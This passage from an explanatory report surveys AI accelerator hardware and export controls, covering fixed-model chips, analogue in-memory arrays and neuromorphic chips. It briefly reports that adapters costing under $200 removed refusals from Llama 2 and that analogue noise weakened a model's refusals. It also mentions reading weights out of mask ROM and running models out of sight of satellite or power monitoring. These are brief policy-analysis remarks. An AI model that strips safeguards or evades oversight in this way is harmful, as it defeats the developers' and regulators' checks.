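The transistor count that factories check also leaves a gap. Groq's first chip had about 27 billion transistors, below the 30-billion limit set by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It would pass the check even though its TPP is above the licence threshold, unless its designer were an unapproved Chinese company. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, which is over the limit.

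Smuggling these machines would be less rewarding than smuggling GPUs. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. A buyer can use a single GPU, but a Groq 3 holds at most half a billion weights, so a smuggler would need dozens of them and the connections between them. The HC1 is the exception, because one card in an ordinary server is a complete product.

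### Exporting a chip with a model inside

A chip with a fixed model has some attractions for an exporting government. Officials would know which model they were releasing and could test it first. The buyer could not use the chip to train a different model or run a stronger one. The chip would lose value as better models appeared, and the buyer would have to return to the manufacturer for each replacement. With a GPU, the seller has little influence over the buyer after delivery.

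Users can still adjust the built-in model's behaviour, however, because Taalas lets them load low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter adds two grids of 4,096 by 16, which together contain less than 1 per cent as many numbers. Users can train adapters on a GPU and store them in the chip's SRAM. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used adapters to remove most of the refusals from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. A government that approved a chip because its model refused dangerous requests could not count on the model continuing to refuse them.

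If someone discovers a dangerous ability or a serious flaw after the sale, the maker cannot replace the weights with an update. It could supply an adapter that corrected the behaviour, but the owner could decline to load it. The maker could not withdraw the model remotely unless it had built a licensing mechanism into the chip. Open models that people have downloaded are just as hard to recall, so for Llama the chip adds little risk beyond what comes from its speed and low power use. It would add more risk for a model that its developer has kept private, because the developer can otherwise still change or withdraw that model.

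Developers normally keep private models on servers they control, where they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. A chip with the model built in gives the buyer a copy that works without a network connection. It also contains the weights in physical form. Hobbyists have read the mask ROMs of old game machines by removing the chips' top layers and photographing the layer underneath. At 6 nanometres this would take electron microscopes and much work, and Taalas's secret encoding would make it harder, but a well-funded state laboratory might manage it. The Next Platform imagined OpenAI and Anthropic ordering such chips, which the two companies would be wise to keep in their own data centres.

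American export rules have few provisions that cover model weights built into a chip. The January 2026 conditions require cloud customers in China to get permission before passing on weights trained on exported chips, but they don't mention built-in weights. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful private models.

Detection would also become harder. Ten HC1 cards and their server draw 2.5 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle. If The Next Platform's guess that DeepSeek R1 would need 35 cards is right, and the new cards use no more power, four such servers could run the model without being detectable from satellite images or electricity records.

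### Which factories can make them

TSMC makes the latest chips for Cerebras and Taalas, and Samsung makes Groq's. The three companies avoid the HBM shortage and most of the difficult packaging, but a government that can influence the two manufacturers can still withhold the chips.

This could change. Groq's first chip exceeded the A100's TPP even though it was made on a 14-nanometre process, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has offered since 2019. SRAM designs also lose less than others on older processes, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. One bit takes about 0.027 square micrometres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 0.021 on both its 5-nanometre process and one of its main 3-nanometre versions. A factory limited to 7 nanometres, as China's best now are in volume, could therefore fit nearly four-fifths as much SRAM in the same area as one using those newer processes. The chips'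 logic would be slower and less efficient, and a large model would need hundreds or thousands of them. China's shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would then matter more than its lack of HBM.

Chips with a built-in model would use that capacity better, since mask ROM is much denser than SRAM. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish strong open models that a manufacturer could build into its chips. The obstacle would be learning to do what Taalas did, which took about 25 people and $30 million.

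Chinese engineers have also proposed putting ordinary DRAM directly on top of a processor made with an older process. In a technique called hybrid bonding, a factory polishes the faces of the two chips and joins their copper contacts without solder. A spacing of 5 micrometres allows 40,000 contacts per square millimetre, far more than HBM uses. Data travels a very short distance over many slow connections, which saves energy and provides high bandwidth without the newest transistors.

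Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, argued in late 2025 that 14-nanometre logic stacked with 18-nanometre DRAM could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre GPUs. Press reports put the design's performance at 120 trillion operations a second and 2 trillion per watt, though these are projections rather than test results. If the figures for both chips are for 16-bit numbers, the design would be more efficient than Nvidia's H100, which achieves 1.4 trillion per watt, but only an eighth as fast.

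The measured results are more modest. In 2022 engineers at Alibaba reported a working chip for recommendation systems that joined 25-nanometre DRAM to 55-nanometre logic. It stored 64 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, a layer covering a processor the size of an H100 would hold about 6.5 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Using 18-nanometre cells might double the layer's capacity. Engineers could also add more layers, but heat from the processor makes DRAM lose its contents faster, and one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack.

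If stacked chips worked well, limits on exporting HBM to China would be much less effective, but controls on factory equipment would still apply. The American rules of October 2022 restricted tools for Chinese factories making logic at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or DRAM at 18 nanometres and below. Both the logic and the DRAM in Wei's proposal fall just within the restricted ranges, so China could build such chips on its existing production lines but would need domestic or smuggled tools to add many more lines.

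## Analogue computing in memory

Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights close to the arithmetic units. Analogue in-memory computing uses electric currents to do the arithmetic in the memory cells, so the weights don't have to move. Researchers have made such chips in older factories than GPUs need and without high-bandwidth memory, which could make them attractive to a country under export controls. But the currents are imprecise. In the most ambitious published experiments of 2026, analogue chips did part of the computation for language models with 8 billion weights, and the models lost accuracy. Training models on analogue chips is much less developed than running them.

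### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

An analogue array is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The chip applies each input as a voltage to one horizontal wire. Each resistor on that wire passes a current equal to the voltage times the resistor's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The currents entering a vertical wire add up, so the current at its end is the sum of these products.

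Take two inputs, 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and four resistors. The conductances are the weights, here 10 and 30 microsiemens on the first vertical wire and 40 and 10 on the second. The currents are in microamps:

| Input | First vertical wire | Second vertical wire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 volts | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| 0.1 volts | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Total current | 5 | 9 |

A conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give each weight two resistors on separate wires and subtract one current from the other. If the first weight were −10 instead of 10, the first total would be 3 − 2 = 1.

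All the multiplications and additions happen at the same time. A grid of 256 by 256 resistors does 65,536 multiply-accumulates in one reading, as many as the first TPU did in a clock cycle. A reading takes much longer than a clock cycle, typically tens of nanoseconds or more, but the chip has the advantage of not fetching weights.

Engineers can use several kinds of memory as the resistor:

| Memory | How it stores a weight | Main advantage | Main drawback |
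|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | Heat switches part of a material between a conducting and a resistive state | Dense, and needs no power to keep its contents | Conductance drifts over time |
| Resistive (RRAM) | Voltage pulses grow or shrink a conducting path through a thin oxide | Simple and dense | Devices differ from one another and wear out |
| Flash | A transistor traps charge that changes its conductance | Factories already make it in volume | Slow to write, and wears out after roughly 10,000 to 100,000 writes |
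| Capacitor-based | A small capacitor holds charge | Fast to write, with little wear | Charge leaks away, so the chip must refresh it |

*Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) adds magnetic, ferroelectric and electrochemical devices to the list and notes that designers can often substitute one type for another. A government therefore could not stop analogue computing by withholding a single type of memory.

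### Noise and drift

A resistor rarely ends up with exactly the intended conductance. If the 40-microsiemens resistor in the example had a conductance of 42 microsiemens, the second total would be 9.4 instead of 9. Chips reduce these errors by writing a value, reading it back and correcting it, but some error remains. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the largest errors come from writing the weights and from converting signals between digital and analogue form.

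Phase-change devices also drift. Their conductance *G* falls with the time *t* since programming:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^−ν

At a typical ν of 0.05, a device loses about 41 per cent of its conductance between one minute and one month after programming. The chip can correct for the average loss by scaling up its outputs, but not fully for differences in drift between devices, so the owner may have to reprogram them from time to time.

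The wires' resistance causes another error, because some voltage is lost along them. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, found that training a network with random noise protects it well against converter rounding and fluctuating devices, but less well against this loss. The loss depends on all the inputs to the array at once, so it doesn't behave like random noise.

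### The cost of converters and extra bits

Most of the steps between matrix multiplications are digital, so each array needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and the output currents back into digital values. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", named after the analogue-to-digital converter, where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analogue computation.

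A rough estimate shows how this happens. Suppose an 8-bit converter uses 2 picojoules per conversion. If it reads a wire with 256 resistors once, it uses 2 ÷ 256, or about 0.008 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. An H100 at peak 8-bit speed uses about 0.7 picojoules in total, so the analogue array looks far better. But to limit errors, a designer might read only 16 resistors at a time and send each 8-bit input one bit at a time. The converter then runs 16 × 8 = 128 times as often and uses 1 picojoule per multiply-accumulate, more than the H100's total.

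Higher precision takes much more energy because every added bit halves the smallest difference that a circuit has to detect, so the noise must fall by half too. In a circuit limited by heat noise, this takes a capacitor four times as large, which needs four times as much energy to charge. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the energy by 4⁴, or 256. Designers therefore accept rounding. An exact total of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights needs 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 bits, but IBM assumes 8-bit converters in its designs for language models. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) proposes varying the converters' resolution so that the more sensitive parts of a network get more bits.

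### Weights that change

Arrays work best when their contents stay fixed. Ulmann and colleagues note that rewriting resistive memory takes time and energy and shortens its life, so arrays are poorly suited to models that are too large to fit and have to be loaded in pieces.

Attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones, causes a similar problem. It multiplies by the stored record of the conversation, which is different for every user and grows with every token. If a busy chip started a new conversation every ten seconds and overwrote the old record each time, a memory device that survives a million writes would wear out in less than four months.

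Most designers leave attention to digital circuits. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024) instead proposes storing attention's record of earlier text in gain cells, which hold charge on small capacitors and can be rewritten quickly with little wear. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) keeps the most important 5 per cent of a recent stretch of conversation in digital memory and the rest in noisy analogue memory. Its tests are simulations that use a noise model fitted to measurements of hundreds of chips.

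### Language models that tolerate noise

In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM researchers Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) showed that further training can make a language model less sensitive to analogue noise. They started with two open models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and the smallest Llama 3.2 (about 1 billion). They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to imitate the original on that text. They added random noise to the copy's weights at every step and capped extreme weights, and the capping helped more than the noise. For Phi-3-mini, this took about 230 hours on 96 older Nvidia GPUs.

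The researchers tested the models with noise like that of an IBM phase-change chip. They simulated the noise on digital hardware because the chip holds only about 4.2 million weights, and Phi-3-mini would need about 900 of them. The simulation assumed digital circuits for attention. Noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's average score on nine tests from 70.0 to 62.0, while the retrained version scored 66.2 with noise. When the researchers rounded the retrained model to 4-bit weights for a digital chip, it scored 66.6. An ordinary GPU can already run a model of that quality, so analogue hardware would have to be faster or use less energy to offer an advantage.

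Noise also made Phi-3-mini less likely to refuse harmful requests. Without retraining, the model refused 82 per cent of them on digital hardware but only 73 per cent with noise, and the second figure varied considerably between simulated chips. The retrained version refused 81 per cent with noise. A developer who tests a model's refusals on a GPU would have to test them again on analogue hardware, and perhaps on several chips.

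*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used real chips for part of the work, in a cluster of 16 prototypes. Each prototype has 28-nanometre flash arrays bonded to a 12-nanometre digital chip. The arrays multiplied by the fixed weights, and digital hardware did everything else. Noise changed each weight by about 15 per cent on average, and the score of Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, fell from 74.8 to 51.2 per cent on a test of school mathematics. The paper estimates that Llama 3 can tolerate only about a fifth of that noise before its score drops by 2 per cent.

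A text-diffusion model of the same size, LLaDA, lost much less. An ordinary language model cannot change a word once it has written it, so one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the answer. A diffusion model starts with blanks, fills in the words it is most confident about and leaves the others until it has more context. To check this explanation, the researchers forced small diffusion models to fix a word either at the start or eight rounds later. In a model with 45 million weights, fixing the word later reduced mismatches in the rest of the text from 84 to 27 per cent. Drawing fresh noise in every round did not help, so the advantage doesn't come from errors averaging out.

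| Model | Test | Digital score | Score with analogue noise | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | Average of nine | 70.0 | 62.0 | Simulation |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | Average of nine | 70.0 | 66.2 | Simulation |
| Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | Average of nine | 45.5 | 40.9 | Simulation |
| Llama 3 8B | School mathematics | 74.8 | 51.2 | Chips, for part of the work |
| LLaDA 8B, 256 rounds | School mathematics | 70.2 | 62.8 | Chips, for part of the work |
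| LLaDA 8B, 512 rounds | School mathematics | 74.1 | 71.2 | Chips, for part of the work |

For the two retrained models, the digital score is that of the original.

The last row looks close to digital quality, but doubling the number of rounds also doubled the time and energy per answer, to 5.6 seconds and 3.15 joules. That averages less than 0.6 watts, which is too low to include everything on sixteen circuit boards, so the figure is of little use for comparing the cluster with a GPU. Unlike IBM with its models, Feng and colleagues did not retrain Llama 3 to tolerate noise. Retraining would probably have narrowed its disadvantage.

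### Peking University's equation solver

In October 2025, news reports compared a Chinese analogue chip favourably with Nvidia's H100. One of them, *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), which Peking University republished, explained that the speed depended on future improvements. The chip also does a different job from a GPU running a language model. It solves matrix equations, where the output of a multiplication is known and the input must be found. These equations are common in wireless communications, scientific computing and some less widely used training methods.

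*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get precise answers from imprecise parts by correcting the answer repeatedly. The method also works with ordinary numbers. For example, a device that can only divide by 8 can still be used to solve 7*x* = 10. The first guess is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. Multiplying that by 7 gives 8.75, which is 1.25 short of 10. Dividing the shortfall by 8 and adding the result to the guess gives 1.406, and another round gives 1.426. The true answer is about 1.429. Each round divides the error by eight, which adds three bits of precision.

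The solver also gained about three bits per round. Its memory cells each have only eight levels, or three bits, but it solved equations with 16 by 16 matrices to 24 bits in about ten rounds. The division can be rough as long as the multiplying back is precise. The researchers got that precision by splitting each number into small pieces and combining the results. In one test with 12-bit numbers, one precise multiplication took 96 rough ones.

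This is a real advance in precision, achieved on chips made with a commercial 40-nanometre process. The claim of a thousandfold speed-up is much weaker. Zuo and colleagues compared their design with one core of an H100, which has nearly 17,000, so even their best case would be slower than the whole GPU. That best case also assumes faster amplifiers and larger arrays than they have built. With the circuit speeds they measured, they project about ten times the speed of one core on a 128 by 128 matrix, and three to five times the energy efficiency. The efficiency comparison is more meaningful because it doesn't depend on the number of cores.

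### Commercial chips

Companies have mostly aimed analogue chips at cameras, laptops and other small devices. The American firm Mythic built a 40-nanometre flash chip that stores about 80 million weights and does up to 25 trillion operations a second on a few watts. Storing the 35-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would take about 440 of these chips.

EnCharge AI, another American company, announced a laptop chip in 2025 that it says performs more than 200 trillion operations a second on about 8 watts. That is roughly eight times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100 at its peak. The chip stores weights in SRAM and adds up charge on metal capacitors, which factories can make much more uniformly than resistive memory. But the SRAM is too small to hold a language model, so the chip still has to fetch most of the weights from separate memory.

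TetraMem, a start-up that makes resistive-memory chips, has reached 11 bits per device, or 2,048 levels, according to USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024). Its co-founder Joshua Yang calls this the highest precision of any known memory technology. Setting a device this precisely takes longer, which matters a great deal for training but little for a model that the owner writes to the chip once.

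### Training on analogue arrays

The backward pass of training uses the same weights with inputs and outputs exchanged, so the chip can run it on the same array by applying voltages to the vertical wires and reading currents from the horizontal ones. Training also requires changing the weights, which is harder.

Training adjusts each weight by very small amounts. Even with 2,048 levels, the smallest step is about 0.05 per cent of a device's range, and many updates are smaller than that, so the device would either not change or change too much. Steps up and down also differ in size. If an upward pulse adds 1 unit and a downward pulse removes 1.2, ten of each lower the weight by 2 units when it should not have changed.

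Wear is a further limit on training. A training run on 15 trillion tokens that updates the weights every 15 million tokens makes a million updates. Flash memory that survives 100,000 writes would fail a tenth of the way through.

One remedy is to collect small updates elsewhere and write them only when they are large enough. In 2018, IBM researchers kept the small changes on capacitors and periodically moved them to phase-change memory. In a partly simulated system, they trained networks with up to about 200,000 weights on simple image tasks, as accurately as in software. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) applies the idea to much larger models, Llamas with 1 and 8 billion weights. The method leaves the original weights, which GPUs have already trained, unchanged and trains only low-rank adapters, the small sets of extra weights that Taalas's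 customers can also add. It improved the models' predictions under simulated noise.

Ulmann and colleagues favour replacing the usual training method, because errors in an analogue backward pass distort the weight updates, and fixing those errors digitally requires converters again. One alternative is equilibrium propagation, in which a circuit settles into a stable state for a given input, then settles again while a weak force pushes its outputs towards the right answer. Each resistor changes according to the difference between its own voltages in the two states, so the circuit needs no backward pass. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania have built circuits that learn by a closely related method, but these have only a few dozen adjustable elements.

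Like other inference chips, analogue arrays could contribute to reinforcement learning by generating attempts at tasks. The developer would have to rewrite the arrays as the model improved, or put the changes in a digital adapter instead. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) proposes such adapters.

### Chips that use noise to draw random samples

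Some companies are designing chips that use electrical noise to produce random samples. Many calculations need such samples, for example when an image generator turns random dots into a picture. Digital chips produce them with long sequences of arithmetic, while a noisy circuit fluctuates randomly without it.

The basic unit of a probabilistic computer is the p-bit, a circuit that switches randomly between 0 and 1. The p-bits connected to it influence how often it is in each state. If two p-bits have a connection of strength *J* that favours agreement, they agree e²ᴶ times as often as they disagree. With *J* = 1, they agree about 88 per cent of the time. A program sets the strengths of many such connections so that the desired patterns occur most often.

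Extropic, an American start-up, has built test chips and a small development board. In 2025 it estimated that its design could match a GPU at generating tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes while using about a ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate came from a simulation of the full system, based on measurements of the company's random-bit circuits. GPUs are inefficient at tasks that small, so the ratio can't be applied to a large image generator, let alone a language model.

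Normal Computing, also American, uses circuits whose voltages vary continuously. A loose spring shakes more than a stiff one, and in suitable units the average square of its movement is 1 divided by its stiffness. The same rule applies to matrices in a network of connected circuits, so measuring how the voltages fluctuate together gives the inverse of a matrix. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a circuit board that does this with eight connected circuits. Any advantage over a GPU would appear only at far larger sizes. The company announced in 2025 that it had sent its first chip design to a factory.

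Larger AI uses of thermodynamic and probabilistic chips remain proposals. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) simulated such a computer producing images like handwritten digits. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), a probabilistic computer works alongside a GPU, which still runs the neural network. No leading language model uses most of its computation to draw samples, so these chips would matter to frontier AI only if developers adopted very different models.

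### Older factories and a wider range of suppliers

Analogue arrays would reduce supply-chain concentration more than Groq's or Cerebras's chips do. Factories in several countries, including China, offer 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are too old for the American presumption of control to apply. Some of the strongest recent work comes from Chinese universities.

But older factories would have to make an enormous amount of silicon. At the density of IBM's research chip, one copy of the 35-billion-weight model would take more than 8,000 chips. Designers could save space by stacking memory cells in many layers, as makers of flash storage do. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection that such stacks could run some trillion-weight models with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of GPUs. The suppliers would be different from those of accelerators, and they include a capable Chinese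 company, YMTC. The American rules of October 2022 already restrict tools for making flash with 128 or more layers, so a government that wanted to limit stacked analogue memory could build on those rules.

The digital parts are another point of control. Feng and colleagues needed a 12-nanometre chip beside their flash arrays, and IBM's design needs 16-bit digital circuits for attention. Future systems could use older processes for these parts too, but would lose some speed and efficiency.

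Counting analogue capacity would be difficult even if export rules clearly included it. The bit length is partly a choice, since Peking University's three-bit cells gave 24-bit answers when the researchers ran them many times. Peak speed is also misleading. Suppose a machine stores all of a model's 35 billion weights and can read every array in 100 nanoseconds. Its peak would be 350,000 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, over 700 times an H100's at 16 bits. But when it serves one user, the layers have to work in order, so if a token needs 200 readings in a row, only about one array in 200 is busy at any time. The peak mostly reflects how many weights the machine can store. Officials would learn more by timing the machine on a standard model and requiring a minimum accuracy.

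Because of noise, two runs of the same model can give different answers, which makes it harder to check a developer's computation by repeating it. On the other hand, Ulmann and colleagues explain that a network trained on one analogue system may not work properly when someone copies its weights to another, because each chip has its own errors. A model that worked only on its original system would be harder to steal than a file. But developers are unlikely to give up the ability to copy their models, and IBM's retraining method is meant to produce one model that works on many chips.

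## Neuromorphic chips

A brain stores information where it computes, and most of its neurons are inactive at any moment. Neuromorphic chips copy one or both of these features, usually with digital circuits instead of the resistor grids of analogue chips. They can run small language models on little power, but those models were trained on GPUs, and nobody has trained a leading model on a neuromorphic chip. Three researchers argue that these chips still make the main methods of AI regulation ineffective. Much of their evidence comes from an IBM chip that does not use spikes and does not learn.

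### A neuron that leaks and fires

In an ordinary neural network, every neuron outputs a number each time the network runs. A spiking neuron usually outputs nothing, and occasionally sends a brief signal called a spike. The standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total, its potential, which grows when spikes arrive and otherwise drains away:

new potential = (leak factor × old potential) + weights of the inputs that have just spiked

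When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the potential returns to zero. Take a neuron with a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 10 and two inputs, A with a weight of 6 and B with a weight of 5:

| Step | Inputs that spike | Left after leak | Added | New potential | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | B | 3 | 5 | 8 | No |
| 3 | None | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
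| 4 | A and B | 2 | 11 | 13 | Yes |
| 5 | A | 0 | 6 | 6 | No |

Spikes A and B make the neuron fire when they arrive together but not when they arrive one after the other, so the timing of spikes carries information. For each input, the chip either adds the whole weight or does nothing, so it never multiplies an input by a weight.

### When few neurons fire

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and an ordinary chip does a million multiply-accumulates to run it once. If only 5 per cent of the inputs spike, an event-driven chip reads 50,000 weights and does 50,000 additions. It saves energy by reading fewer weights and doing less arithmetic.

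But one step of spikes holds much less information than one set of ordinary numbers, so spiking networks often need several steps to do the same job. With eight steps at 5 per cent activity, the layer needs 400,000 additions. At 20 per cent activity it needs 1.6 million, which is more operations than the ordinary version needs. An addition uses less energy than a multiply-accumulate, but the chip still has to read the weight, which usually takes more energy than either.

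Some newer chips avoid the extra steps by sending a number with each spike. These chips perform a multiplication for every nonzero value, so they save work only on the zeros. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce more zeros by setting small values to zero. This removed up to 76 per cent of the multiply-accumulates with little loss of quality. They project that it would make generation up to 5.4 times as fast on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, but they have not measured the speedup.

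GPUs gain less from scattered zeros than event-driven chips do, because their arithmetic units work in lockstep and their memory delivers data in long blocks. But when a GPU serves many users at once, their inputs have zeros in different places, so the GPU uses almost every weight it fetches for at least one of them. An event-driven chip therefore has its largest advantage when it serves one user and few of the network's neurons are active.

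### Training through a threshold

Standard training calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a spiking neuron, a slight change almost always has no effect. At step 2 in the example, the potential was 8 and the neuron did not fire. Raising B's weight from 5 to 5.1 would bring the potential to 8.1, and the neuron still would not fire. The training software therefore calculates a slope of zero, which does not indicate whether to raise or lower the weight.

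*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that spiking neurons are also awkward to train on GPUs. Each step depends on the neuron's potential after the previous step, so the GPU cannot process the steps in parallel, and all-or-nothing spikes give the training software imprecise information.

One remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network uses the real threshold when it runs forward, but the training software substitutes a smooth slope when it works backwards. Richter and colleagues do this for their method of zeroing small values, so that values that narrowly miss the threshold get most of the correction. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, inputs of 0.45 and 0.2 both give an output of zero and have a true slope of zero, but the software uses a slope of 0.27 for the first and 0.0025 for the second.

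Engineers can also train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one. A neuron that would output 0.6 becomes one that fires in six steps out of ten. Using more steps reduces the rounding error but takes more time and more spikes.

Local learning rules don't need the backward pass. In one such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger if its input spikes just before the neuron fires and weaker if it spikes just after. A chip can apply this rule as it runs, using only information available at the connection. But the rule doesn't directly account for whether the network's final answer was right, and nobody has trained a competitive language model this way.

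### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Each of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips has 120 small cores with their own memory. Intel built the largest Loihi machine, Hala Point, in 2024 for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. It has 1,152 chips and about 1.15 billion neurons. Intel says Hala Point can perform up to 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second on ordinary neural networks, about as many as ten H100s.

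The best-documented language model on Loihi 2 is much smaller than the largest that Hala Point could hold. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 370 million weights on 24 chips, without its first and last layers. The model passes 16-bit numbers between neurons instead of simple spikes. Its original weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the hardware can add and subtract instead of multiplying. Its developers trained it on GPUs.

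The table compares the chips on long texts of 16,000 tokens. The Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, ran an ordinary transformer with 500 million weights.

| Hardware | Generating (tokens/s) | Generating (mJ/token) | Reading a prompt (tokens/s) | Reading a prompt (mJ/token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| One H100, same model | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
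| Jetson Orin Nano | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 did best at generating text for one user. When processing a long prompt in parallel, the H100 was 13 times as fast as the Loihi chips and used a quarter of the energy per token.

The H100's result for generation is implausibly poor. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second. In a test described below, IBM's engineers got 406 tokens a second from one H100 on a model eight times as large. The software in the Loihi comparison probably left the GPU idle most of the time. The Jetson comparison is fairer but still favours Loihi, because the transformer used 16-bit weights and was a better model, averaging 51 per cent on six language tests against 40 per cent for the model on Loihi. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites larger gains from Loihi 2, with up to ten times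 less energy and four times the speed of small GPUs.

### SpiNNaker 2, SpikingBrain and Darwin

SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small Arm processors on each chip and can run both spiking and ordinary networks. In 2023, researchers ran a recurrent language model on one chip. The model's neurons sent signals only when their values crossed a threshold, and it predicted text about as well as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before transformers. It was the first language model on a neuromorphic chip to do so, but it was tiny by 2023 standards.

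Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have produced much larger brain-inspired models, though on conventional hardware. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, that the team trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The team says the models match many open transformers while using less than 2 per cent of the training data. But the team started from models that others had already trained, and that figure excludes the earlier training, when most of the learning happened.

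The second version has 5 billion weights. Pan and colleagues made it by converting Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using fewer than 7,000 hours of Nvidia A100 time. It kept over 95 per cent of the original's performance on general tests. On GPUs it begins answering a prompt of 4 million tokens in about a tenth of the time Qwen3-4B takes. That gain comes from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from spikes. In the version for neuromorphic chips, 64 per cent of the possible spikes are absent. A simulated circuit used 46 to 48 per cent less power than one doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. This saving is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold advantages that people sometimes claim for brain-like computing.

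Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, has 960 Darwin 3 chips and draws about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The university calls it the first neuromorphic computer with more than two billion neurons. TechBriefly's *Chinese researchers unveil Darwin Monkey AI brain with 2B neurons* (2025) compares its neuron count with Hala Point's, but neuron count does not indicate how well a machine runs AI. Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-like" version of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's published models range from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights, and the largest would not fit in the machine's roughly 100 billion connections if each held one weight.

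Specialised circuits may do better than these general research machines. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a reprogrammable chip running a spiking model with about 1.5 billion weights. The chip was 2.2 times as fast as a GPU and did nearly 20 times as much work per unit of energy. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale model, and that the largest spiking language models demonstrated so far are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the language models in wide use.

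### IBM's NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole, which the company describes as inspired by the brain, resembles a brain mostly in keeping memory next to computation. It is a clocked digital chip that multiplies matrices and does not use spikes. Each of its 256 cores has 0.75 megabytes of SRAM (192 megabytes in total), and together the cores can read 13 terabytes a second from it. The weights stay in this memory while the model runs. NorthPole is therefore closer in design to Groq's chips than to Loihi 2.

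In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) tested the NorthPole chip on a language model with 3 billion weights. They put each of the model's 14 layers on its own card and split the output layer between two more. The 16 cards fitted in one ordinary server, drew 672 watts in total, and served 28 users at once at about 1,000 tokens a second each.

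| Hardware | Users at once | Tokens/s per card | Time per token (ms) | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 1,772 | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| One H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| One H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| One L4, a smaller Nvidia GPU | 64 | 1,381 | 46 | 0.052 |

IBM's headline claim of a 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency comes from the first two rows, which compare a NorthPole system serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. The advantage is about ninefold when the H100 serves 16 users, and 2.2-fold against the L4, though the L4's users wait far longer for each token. IBM also assumed that a GPU draws the same power however few users it serves, which probably understates the H100's efficiency in the second row.

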